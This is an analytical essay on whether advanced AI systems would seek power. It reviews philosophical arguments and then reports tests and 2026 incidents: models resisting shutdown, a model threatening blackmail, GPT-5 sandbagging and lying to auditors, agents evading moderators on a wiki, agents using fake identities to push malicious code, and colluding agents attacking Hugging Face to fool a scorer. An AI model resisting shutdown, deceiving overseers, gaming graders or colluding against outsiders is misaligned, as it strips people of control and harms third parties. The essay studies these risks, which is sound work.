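Thorstad notes that many arguments that an AI system will pursue whatever is useful to its goals assume that it maximises something like expected utility. Omohundro defended this assumption with the example of a traveller who keeps driving between three cities because their preferences are circular. More generally, an agent whose preferences break certain rules might accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. According to this argument, an advanced AI system would avoid such losses, so it will behave as if it maximised expected utility. Bales rejects this argument at three points.

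The first is that one of the rules doesn't have this kind of support. It requires, roughly, that an agent be willing to risk a bad outcome for a small benefit if the risk is tiny enough. Someone who breaks the rule might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of disaster, a 0.01% chance, or any smaller one. That may be odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will always avoid guaranteed losses. A company board can vote for plan X over plan Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even if each member's preferences are perfectly consistent. Companies with such boards still survive in highly competitive markets, perhaps because rivals rarely get a chance to exploit them. Making a machine's preferences perfectly consistent would take a lot of computation, and developers might gain more by teaching it about finance or fraud.

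Finally, any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. Someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. They end up with the same apple and three pence less, but this could still maximise their utility if they value an apple more at the end of the day than at the start. We can explain any behaviour this way if we choose the utilities freely, so we can't predict what an agent will do until we know what sort of outcomes it cares about.

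Bales concludes that developers' efforts may push AI systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, and that the systems' goals may matter more. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's hope of predicting a machine's behaviour from rationality alone, but a smaller one for the claim that a particular system will seek power. The warehouse system could have inconsistent preferences about fruit and still recognise that the administrator password would help with its deliveries.

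### Are the plans themselves dangerous?

Some writers try to avoid questions about an AI system's motives. Zack Davis has described instrumental convergence as a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, rather than about AI psychology. Rob Bensinger gave a more detailed version in 2023. He considered all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks that picking one at random, with the odds depending on its length, and pressing a button to carry it out would very probably kill everyone, even if the plan's author didn't hate people, because the danger lies in the task.

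If this were right, most of the objections above would be irrelevant. Even if Pinker were right about motives and Drexler about agents, a sufficiently ambitious plan would still be dangerous, whoever or whatever produced it.

Bensinger claims that most of the plans that achieve one difficult goal are dangerous. Turner replies that this is "success-conditioned convergence", a claim about plans, whereas instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour power. Most of the possible routes up a mountain might be deadly even if nearly every climber takes the safe path.

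Turner argues that both claims also depend on AI psychology, meaning anything that affects how a system chooses its next action. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies only to some ways of choosing, and not, for example, to the Pac-Man that always dies. Bensinger's claim depends on how a system picks from the successful plans. It could pick at random, with odds based on each plan's length, but a system with a strong aversion to lying would pick differently.

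Suppose 1,000 plans would produce the brain emulation, and 990 of them are dangerous. A system that picks a plan at random will choose a dangerous one 99% of the time, but a system that reliably rejects dangerous plans will choose one of the other ten.

Rejecting dangerous plans may make success less likely. If the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of working and the best safe one has 70%, choosing the safe plan lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. AI researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Turner argues that the size of this tax depends on facts about the world, such as the laws of physics and the available technology, while the system's psychology determines whether it accepts the tax. A system will choose the safe plan if it cares enough about avoiding the danger, but a system that cares only about success will choose the dangerous one.

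How much of the danger comes from the task, rather than the system, depends on the task. If there is no safe way to succeed, as with the task of torturing everyone forever, the danger comes from the task. If safe plans are easy to find and work as well as unsafe ones, any danger comes from the system. Bensinger and Davis have in mind tasks in between, where safe plans exist but are rare.

Turner's criticism is correct, but the number of dangerous plans still matters, because no system's judgement will be perfect. Suppose the careful system keeps all ten safe plans but fails to recognise 1% of the dangerous ones. About ten dangerous plans will get through, so if it picks at random from what remains, it has about a 50% chance of choosing a dangerous one. If only 500 of the 1,000 plans were dangerous, the same error rate would make that chance about 1%. The system could therefore need much better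 judgement on a harder task, even if its motives stayed the same.

Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture that training a system very hard to succeed may, by default, give it a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. Someone who believes this has to explain how such training affects the system's other values, and whether it would weaken an aversion that lowers the success rate. Companies might also prefer to sell the system that succeeds 90% of the time, but that argument is about economic competition, and it assumes that customers won't pay for safety.

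## Would training produce AI systems that seek power?

Turner conjectured that training a system very hard to succeed might make it choose dangerous plans. To judge this conjecture, we have to look at how developers make AI systems, since nobody draws a real system's goals at random. In pre-training, the developers of a language model train a neural network to predict a vast amount of human writing. In post-training, they use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. If the resulting system seeks power, something in this process probably caused it to.

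### How training could reward power-seeking

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, clearly states the training argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he doesn't accept it. According to this argument, developers train a model on a wide variety of long tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining as much power as possible is one of the strategies that help with all of them. The model generalizes from this, either acquiring a tendency to seek power or starting to reason about each task in a way that leads it to seek power as a means. It then treats the real world as another task and seeks power there too, at people's expense.

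How strongly training pushes a model to seek power depends on what the graders reward. Suppose a model completes 50% of its tasks with the computer access its developers gave it, and 70% if it also uses stolen passwords. If the graders look only at the finished work, training will favour stealing. If they also inspect the model's methods on half the tasks, and give no credit when they find a stolen password, stealing will earn less reward.

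| Strategy | Success on inspected tasks | Success on other tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never steals passwords | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always steals them | 0% | 70% | 35% |
| Steals them only when nobody will inspect | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The inspections make honesty better than constant theft, but a model that can predict them does best. Some models may already be able to predict inspections. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

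*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could even strengthen bad motives. A misaligned system would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that led to it. After training, the system would seek power more directly.

But a system that sincerely wanted to help would earn the same reward, and training would reinforce its motives too. The argument gives a reason to think training might fail to remove a harmful goal, but we still need to know how the system would get one.

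### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

One possibility is reward misspecification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an agent that researchers trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A beginner rarely wins a race, so rewarding only wins would give it little to learn from. The researchers instead rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

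The other possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game with many chests and few keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. When they moved the agent to a game with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

A better reward would have fixed the boat's behavior, but not necessarily the key collector's, because the researchers were already rewarding the right thing. In their game, getting keys and opening chests nearly always went together, so the agent couldn't learn from the rewards which of them mattered.

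The key collector is the more interesting case for instrumental convergence because developers who reward an agent for reaching a goal also reward it for using reliable means to that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if power was a reliable means in training, an agent might therefore come to want power for its own sake. It would then have the kind of drive toward power that Pinker and LeCun denied, even without an evolutionary history of fighting for dominance.

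### What can we prove about trained agents?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to show mathematically that a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. They use Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable agents, but consider only goals consistent with the agent's training.

Krakovna and Kramar illustrate this restriction with CoinRun, a game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could have learned to go to the coin or to go to the end, and its behaviour would have been the same. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training its "training-compatible goal set". They assume that the agent learns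 one of these goals, and that each is equally likely.

Suppose we train a robot in one warehouse and then move it to a new building, from which it can't return. It can switch itself off, or go to one of three rooms and stay there. It never visited any of these places in training, so we can't infer from its training how much reward its goal assigns to them. Swapping the rewards of two places in the new building gives another goal that fits the training equally well.

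This step works only if the robot couldn't have gone to the new building during training. If it could have, a goal that gave one of the new rooms a huge reward would have made it leave the warehouse, so that goal wouldn't fit what it did.

In the model, the robot gets the shutdown reward only once, but it gets a room's reward at every step it stays there. With γ at 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times as much as a single visit, so shutdown is best only if its reward is at least ten times as large as any room's.

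For any goal under which shutdown is best, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms. That room now has the large reward, and the robot can collect it repeatedly, so it stays on. Doing this with each of the three rooms gives three different goals. For every goal that favours shutdown, there are at least three that don't, so the robot avoids shutdown under at least three quarters of the goals. With n places that the robot can keep returning to, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 places. The robot has to be patient enough for these places to be worth reaching, and more distant ones require more patience.

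The true fraction can be much higher. If the four rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown would be best in only about one in 4,000 cases, largely because this model gives the robot no further reward once it is off. In Turner and colleagues' model, a robot that is off keeps collecting reward, and for a patient robot with the same choice, shutdown would be best in a quarter of cases.

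Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and hope later work will relax them. Besides the ones above, they assume that no reward is negative. This matters because a robot that lost a point for every minute it spent in a room would do better to switch itself off. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely is the hardest to accept. The agent in CoinRun learned a simple goal, going to the end of the level, rather than an arbitrary one that happened to fit its training, and it pursued the same goal in the new levels. If we had taught our robot to switch itself off on request in the old warehouse, we would expect at least some of that lesson to carry over to the new building. The model rules this out because it assumes the rewards there could be anything. Turner's example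 of the network that learned to add is a warning against the same kind of counting.

The proof shows that an agent may behave perfectly throughout training and still have a goal that would make it resist shutdown in a new situation. How likely this is depends on which goals training tends to favour, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### How misaligned would a system have to be?

Training often goes wrong in small ways, so it would be surprising if AI systems had exactly the goals we wanted. Thorstad thinks many writers move too quickly from this to predicting catastrophe, through what he calls the "argument from misalignment". Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned systems and that these systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Its conclusion is that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true.

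Thorstad's objection is that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, and the first premise is easy to believe if it includes systems like this. But nobody expects a small excess of enthusiasm for green tea to end in the overthrow of humanity. For the second premise to be plausible, the misalignment has to be much more severe. Thorstad describes two forms it could take:

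- Catastrophic underweighting means that the system objects far too little to people losing power.
- Rapid swamping means that the system could achieve so much of some other goal that it would outweigh even a strong objection.

Suppose a system gives each new medicine it discovers a value of 1, and its designers want it to give human disempowerment a value of −1,000,000. If it gives disempowerment a value of −10 instead, this is catastrophic underweighting, since 11 extra medicines would be enough to justify a takeover. If it has the intended value of −1,000,000 but could discover two million extra medicines by taking over, the value of the medicines still outweighs that of disempowerment. A limit on the total value of medicines would prevent this.

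Thorstad grants that both kinds of training failure happen, and that people may not notice them, because AI systems are hard to interpret and one that wanted to disempower us would have good reason to hide it. But he doesn't think these failures will be anywhere near severe enough to make AI systems try to disempower us. Developers could easily misspecify a reward if they had to write it as a formula, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos, but a superintelligent system wouldn't need such crude instructions. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as developers train more capable systems in a wider range of situations. The agent that hoarded keys knew nothing outside its game, whereas any modern language model can explain why it is pointless to collect keys and ignore the chests.

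He is right that a video-game agent is poor evidence about how a superintelligence would treat people. But a language model's ability to explain the mistake, like GPT-4o's sensible answers about curing cancer, is weak evidence of what the model has learned to pursue. Training on a wide range of tasks should help a model learn the right goals, as long as the rewards are right. If the graders in our example keep rewarding undetected theft, training on more tasks will only teach the model to steal in more situations.

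### Can we just tell an AI system what we want?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend building "language agents", which they think would avoid most of these problems. A language agent combines a language model with a set of text files containing ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires and plans. The agent records what it observes around it, then prompts the language model with everything in the files to decide what to do.

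Researchers had already built such agents for a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, Sam Moore, began one day with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day talking to his neighbours about it, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

Nobody had to design a reward for campaigning. Similarly, if we told a language agent to win the boat race, it would have no reason to go round in circles hitting targets. If we told another to open chests and explained what keys were for, it would collect only as many keys as it needed. We could also add rules, such as not harming people. If an agent did plan to seize power, we could read the plan in its files or have a simpler AI system check them.

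Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's estimates to illustrate how much difference this could make. The estimates imply a risk of about 10% that people will catastrophically lose control if someone builds artificial general intelligence. The table shows how this risk changes if language agents make three of the premises less likely.

| Step in the argument | Carlsmith | Modest reductions | Large reductions |
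|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems then seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| This grows until humanity is disempowered | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | About 10% | About 1.9% | About 0.05% |

The reductions illustrate Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument and don't come from measurements. The argument was a good one for the agents of 2023, whose builders took a finished language model and gave it a goal in plain English. It depends on the model having no goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that secretly promotes its own aims while planning a Valentine's Day party. They think this would be very difficult, because the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, and it would have to leave any long-term scheme in files that people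 can read.

That reassurance is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning to train models directly on long tasks, because the models learn what gets rewarded as well as what their instructions mean. A model that can recognise a test can probably recognise that it is acting as an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warned that if reinforcement learning produced better agents, people would have an incentive to invest in it. They suggested using it only for narrow skills and leaving the overall planning to a system whose reasons we can read.

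### Does the argument assume a single-minded machine?

Amodei doubts the training argument for a different reason. He calls it "a vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof, and says that those who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such neat stories turn out to be wrong. He thinks the argument assumes that a model will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal by whatever means best achieve it.

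According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated than this. A model picks up a huge range of humanlike motives and characters from human writing during pre-training. Post-training seems mainly to select among these characters rather than give the model a completely new goal. It can also teach the model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out the means from the goal alone.

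Yudkowsky replied that nobody had assumed a single goal, and that writers talk about a machine that wants only paperclips because it simplifies the explanation. He expects the same result from a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things.

As in his argument with Soares, one goal that the machine can never fully satisfy would be enough to keep it gathering resources. Its behaviour could then look single-minded even though it had other goals.

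Yudkowsky is right that adding more goals of this kind doesn't make a machine safer. But humanlike motives also include restraints, such as those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. If a model inherits enough of these restraints and post-training doesn't remove them, it might not seize power even if power would be useful to it in many ways.

The reply also doesn't refute Amodei's point about learning how to do a task. A programming agent might understand that taking over a data centre would make its software more likely to get finished. But if training has taught it to write code, rather than to do whatever makes finished code most likely, it may just keep writing code. Likewise, an accountant can see that fraud would raise the firm's profits without being tempted to commit it.

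Defenders of the training argument can answer that habits like these work best on familiar tasks. On a long and unfamiliar task, a system that searches for whatever works should do better, and developers want systems that succeed at such tasks. It seems plausible to me that training therefore favors such systems, but the argument leaves open whether this pressure is strong enough to overcome everything else a model has learned.

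Amodei expects training to produce many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the scheme would achieve. He considers misalignment a real risk, but denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles.

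He supports this with an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat and then trained it in real training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks Claude had concluded that it must be a "bad person" and acted accordingly. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the researchers find flaws in the environments.

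This result is hard to explain just by saying that power is useful. Cheating was equally possible under both instructions, but the instructions changed what cheating implied about Claude's character. The experiment supports Amodei's view that models are psychologically complicated. It also means that a small mistake in training can spread to behaviour that nobody was rewarding, and it may be difficult to predict which mistakes will do this.

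### Training for a high score

Christiano's concern is closer to the original training argument. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described the method in November 2026 as a temporary fix. The method gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which isn't the same as helping people, and more capable models are learning to exploit the difference. An early agent trained this way to grasp a ball instead learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people rating it.

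A system that cared about its long-term reward would have a reason to seek power. In the March 2026 talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen argued that such a system would try to secure complete control over its reward if it was confident of succeeding. Its future reward isn't safe as long as people can change it or switch the system off, so complete control means preventing them from doing either. This is a case of instrumental convergence in which the final goal comes from the training method.

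As Turner would object, training uses reward to adjust a network and generally needn't make the network want reward, but it can apparently produce something close to a reward-seeker. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic trained in environments vulnerable to cheating later engaged in much more serious misconduct in simulated tests. Anthropic set out to create a badly behaved model, so we can't use this result to estimate how often ordinary training would do the same. It is still evidence against the idea that humanlike motives from pre-training will always restrain a model.

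Cohen mentions several possible remedies. Developers could train a system to imitate people, make it care only about reward in the near future, or make it pessimistic, so that it avoids actions whose results it can't predict. All of these seem to make a system less capable, so a company that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Cohen concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

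In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

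In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover if it arrives within the year.

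Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's illustrative figures for general AI were between 0.05% and 1.9%. Much of the gap between their figures and Christiano's probably comes from what they expect developers to build. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had in mind agents that take their goals from sentences we can read, while Christiano expects systems whose motives come from the scores they get in training. His figures are a personal judgement and depend heavily on his forecast of how fast AI will improve. He expects better graders and fewer opportunities to cheat to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will help to find one that does.

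## What have experiments and incidents shown about today's AI systems?

Christiano's forecast is about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers have also tested existing ones, and in 2026 some AI agents broke rules on the real internet. It is often hard to tell why they did it because a desire for control, a habit and a calculation can all lead to the same action, as with the warehouse system and its password.

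Researchers can learn more by running several versions of a test. They can vary the goal, since a system with a standing drive toward power should take the password whether its job is to deliver parcels or translate letters. They can also make the password useless for the job and see whether the system still takes it. The instructions must also be clear, because a system told to get the parcels out "whatever it takes" may interpret that as permission.

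### Do models resist being switched off?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

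These models had a task to finish, and based on the information they had, the shutdown would only interrupt it, so Thorstad doesn't find the result surprising. When the researchers added a request to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | How often Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% to 95% |
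| Comply with it | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Put this ahead of literally any other instruction | 2% |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, removed more of the ambiguity in 2025. When they told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep asking for the next task, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

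The second result counts against a drive to survive in these models, at least in this situation. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more once it knew that the shutdown was permanent, whereas one that cared only about the maths problems would have had less reason to resist, since a better model was about to take over. As Bostrom pointed out, an agent may not need to survive if something else will carry on its work. However, a model that simply followed clear instructions would also have behaved as these models did.

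Thorstad illustrates how an agent can want to continue and still stop when asked. His dog picked up something disgusting on a walk and dropped it when told to. The dog would rather have eaten it, but once asked to drop it, preferred dropping it to keeping it. GPT-5 may likewise prefer finishing its problems to stopping, but prefer to stop once someone has told it to.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that this is much evidence that future systems will resist when shutdown would prevent them from causing an existential catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models. He adds that a catastrophe would interfere with many goals an agent might have.

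He is right that the test tells us little about catastrophes. But an off switch that works only if someone words the request well is not very comforting. An engineer in an emergency might not explain which command to use or why the shutdown is necessary. Even a 2% failure rate would mean about 200 failures in 10,000 shutdowns. All of these models are from 2025, so the exact rates matter less now than the lesson about ambiguous instructions.

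### Does bad behaviour depend on the goal?

In a test reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. According to Thorstad, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested took harmful actions in at least some scenarios, including corporate espionage and, in extreme cases, actions that could have led to someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test.

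The shutdown would have ended both Claude and its work, so Claude might have been protecting either one. To separate these motives, Anthropic also tested versions of the scenario in which the replacement model would pursue the same goal. Some models still resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain as a way of achieving that goal.

The models' threats to the supervisor could be evidence of a drive to survive, but the story itself may also have influenced the models. The emails contained a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret, which are common elements of thrillers. Language models are trained on many such stories, so the models might have been playing the part that this one seemed to offer. That would be a different cause from a calculation about power, and closer to what Amodei expects, but the threat would still be a problem for a real supervisor who received it.

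*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* has better evidence about the role of goals. The goal that developers wrote into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, significantly affected how GPT-5 behaved. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, or used tools after explicitly promising not to. It also sometimes deliberately did badly on a test to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than o3.

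Doing badly on purpose to keep one's abilities is close to what Bostrom would predict, since those abilities were useful for the goal. But if deception depends heavily on how someone states the goal, it looks more like a means than a standing drive. In that case, developers could reduce it by, for example, not telling a model that only one thing matters, though the model's users might still tell it that.

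He, Li and colleagues looked for instrumental goals more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They suspected that models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, would be more likely to pursue such goals than models trained on human ratings, so they compared the two. In one case, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself, which fits the thesis because more copies might earn more money. To rule out a habit of self-copying, we would also need to know whether the model copied itself when copies were no use.

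### Do models behave well because they suspect a test?

Good results are harder to interpret if models change their behaviour when they notice a test, as Christiano says they do. Suppose an older model uses stolen credentials in 40% of test scenarios and a newer one in 2%. The credentials would presumably be about as useful to both models, so something else would have to explain the difference. The newer model might object more strongly to stealing, which would support critics like Thorstad, who think a system's other values can keep it from pursuing everything useful.

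But the newer model might be better at recognising tests. If it suspected a test in 95% of scenarios and never stole in those, but stole in 40% of the rest, its overall theft rate would be the same 2%. It would then be as willing to steal as the older model whenever it thought nobody was checking.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Researchers at OpenAI found that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. For example, it might conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the correct response is to refuse a dangerous one. By the end of one kind of training, some models reasoned so elaborately about how someone might be grading them that the researchers had trouble telling whether the models thought they were being tested.

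### Agents on an old wiki

A test can always differ from the real world in some way that matters, so the incidents of 2026 are a useful check. In one of them, AI agents took over DseWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers. Reuters reported that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had used the wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

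According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents started posting lists of links on 24 May, and a moderator cleaned up what looked like spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On 19 June, they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies whose names came at the end of the alphabet, and one agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page disappeared.

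The agents also made some edits under the name of one of the site's administrators. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes the researchers' report, which doesn't explain these edits. Volunteers soon found that agents had used other websites too. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents were "even more persistent and clever in finding ways to collude" than he and his colleagues had thought. These agents had permission to use the web, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

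The wiki was useful to the agents only because it held answers, and they protected it for as long as they were using it. People usually defend a resource they depend on too, so this is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. Activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits on a different subject in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, so we can't tell whether they would have abandoned the wiki on their own once the test was over.

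### Agents posing as people

The second incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went outside the task and did something to real people or organisations.

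AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run in 35. However, most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent pieces of evidence.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found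 and used the accounts it left behind.

AISI concludes that the agents did these things to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent think it couldn't succeed without going outside the task. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

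No agent tried to attack AISI's own computers or break out of the sandbox. Those computers could have given an agent more resources, so they would have been an obvious target for one that wanted power for its own sake. AISI is still unsure whether the agents knew that the people they were dealing with were real. If an agent thought it was in a fictional exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it believed were real, though the effect on the maintainer was the same.

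### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Investigators from the nonprofit METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

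OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one of them began looking for a way to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used the system this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They got into parts of its systems and copied private data.

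The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had obtained the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the one they had already calculated. Their attack was skilful but unnecessary. Taylor's argument about misguided power-seeking describes this kind of mistake.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the attack ended, and disclosed the incident two days later.

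### Were the agents seeking power?

The agents gained power in the ordinary sense, including passwords, access to other people's computers and the help of hundreds of other agents. To find out why, METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. The systems labelled every motive they found, so one agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
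|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR's investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the general picture fits other evidence that the agents were mostly looking for ways to get a passing grade. One agent, which coordinated much of the wider work on the message board but was not a main coordinator of the attack, hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the software in the agents' tasks. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest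 in a company it had just broken into. But this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

The sacrifices are harder to reconcile with a drive to survive. Some of the agents' experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out, or make it fail its own task. Agents took part anyway, sometimes after others pressured them. One agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone ahead.

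Many of these agents thought they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. One with plenty of time left reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". An agent with more to lose made the opposite choice, cancelling an experiment it had prepared shortly before submitting its work. It thought the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful to it and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task.

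This looks like the kind of calculation defenders of instrumental convergence describe, but an agent that cared only about its own grade would have had no reason to help the others after its own chances were gone. Some agents wrote that an experiment wouldn't benefit them and ran it anyway. METR thinks they had a general inclination to help their "peers". Such an inclination might come from human writing or from training agents to work in teams. It made the group more dangerous than the same number of selfish agents would have been.

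In Vaid's experiments, agents copied each other's cheating without agreeing on anything, but the agents on the message board formed a coalition in which they divided up the work, held one another to promises and developed rules for who could stop a risky action. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work, directly or indirectly, from a single coordinator, which had gained influence over many agents it had no authority to direct.

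The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. The agents understood well enough what people really wanted, but that understanding, in which Thorstad and Pinker put some trust, had little effect on what they did.

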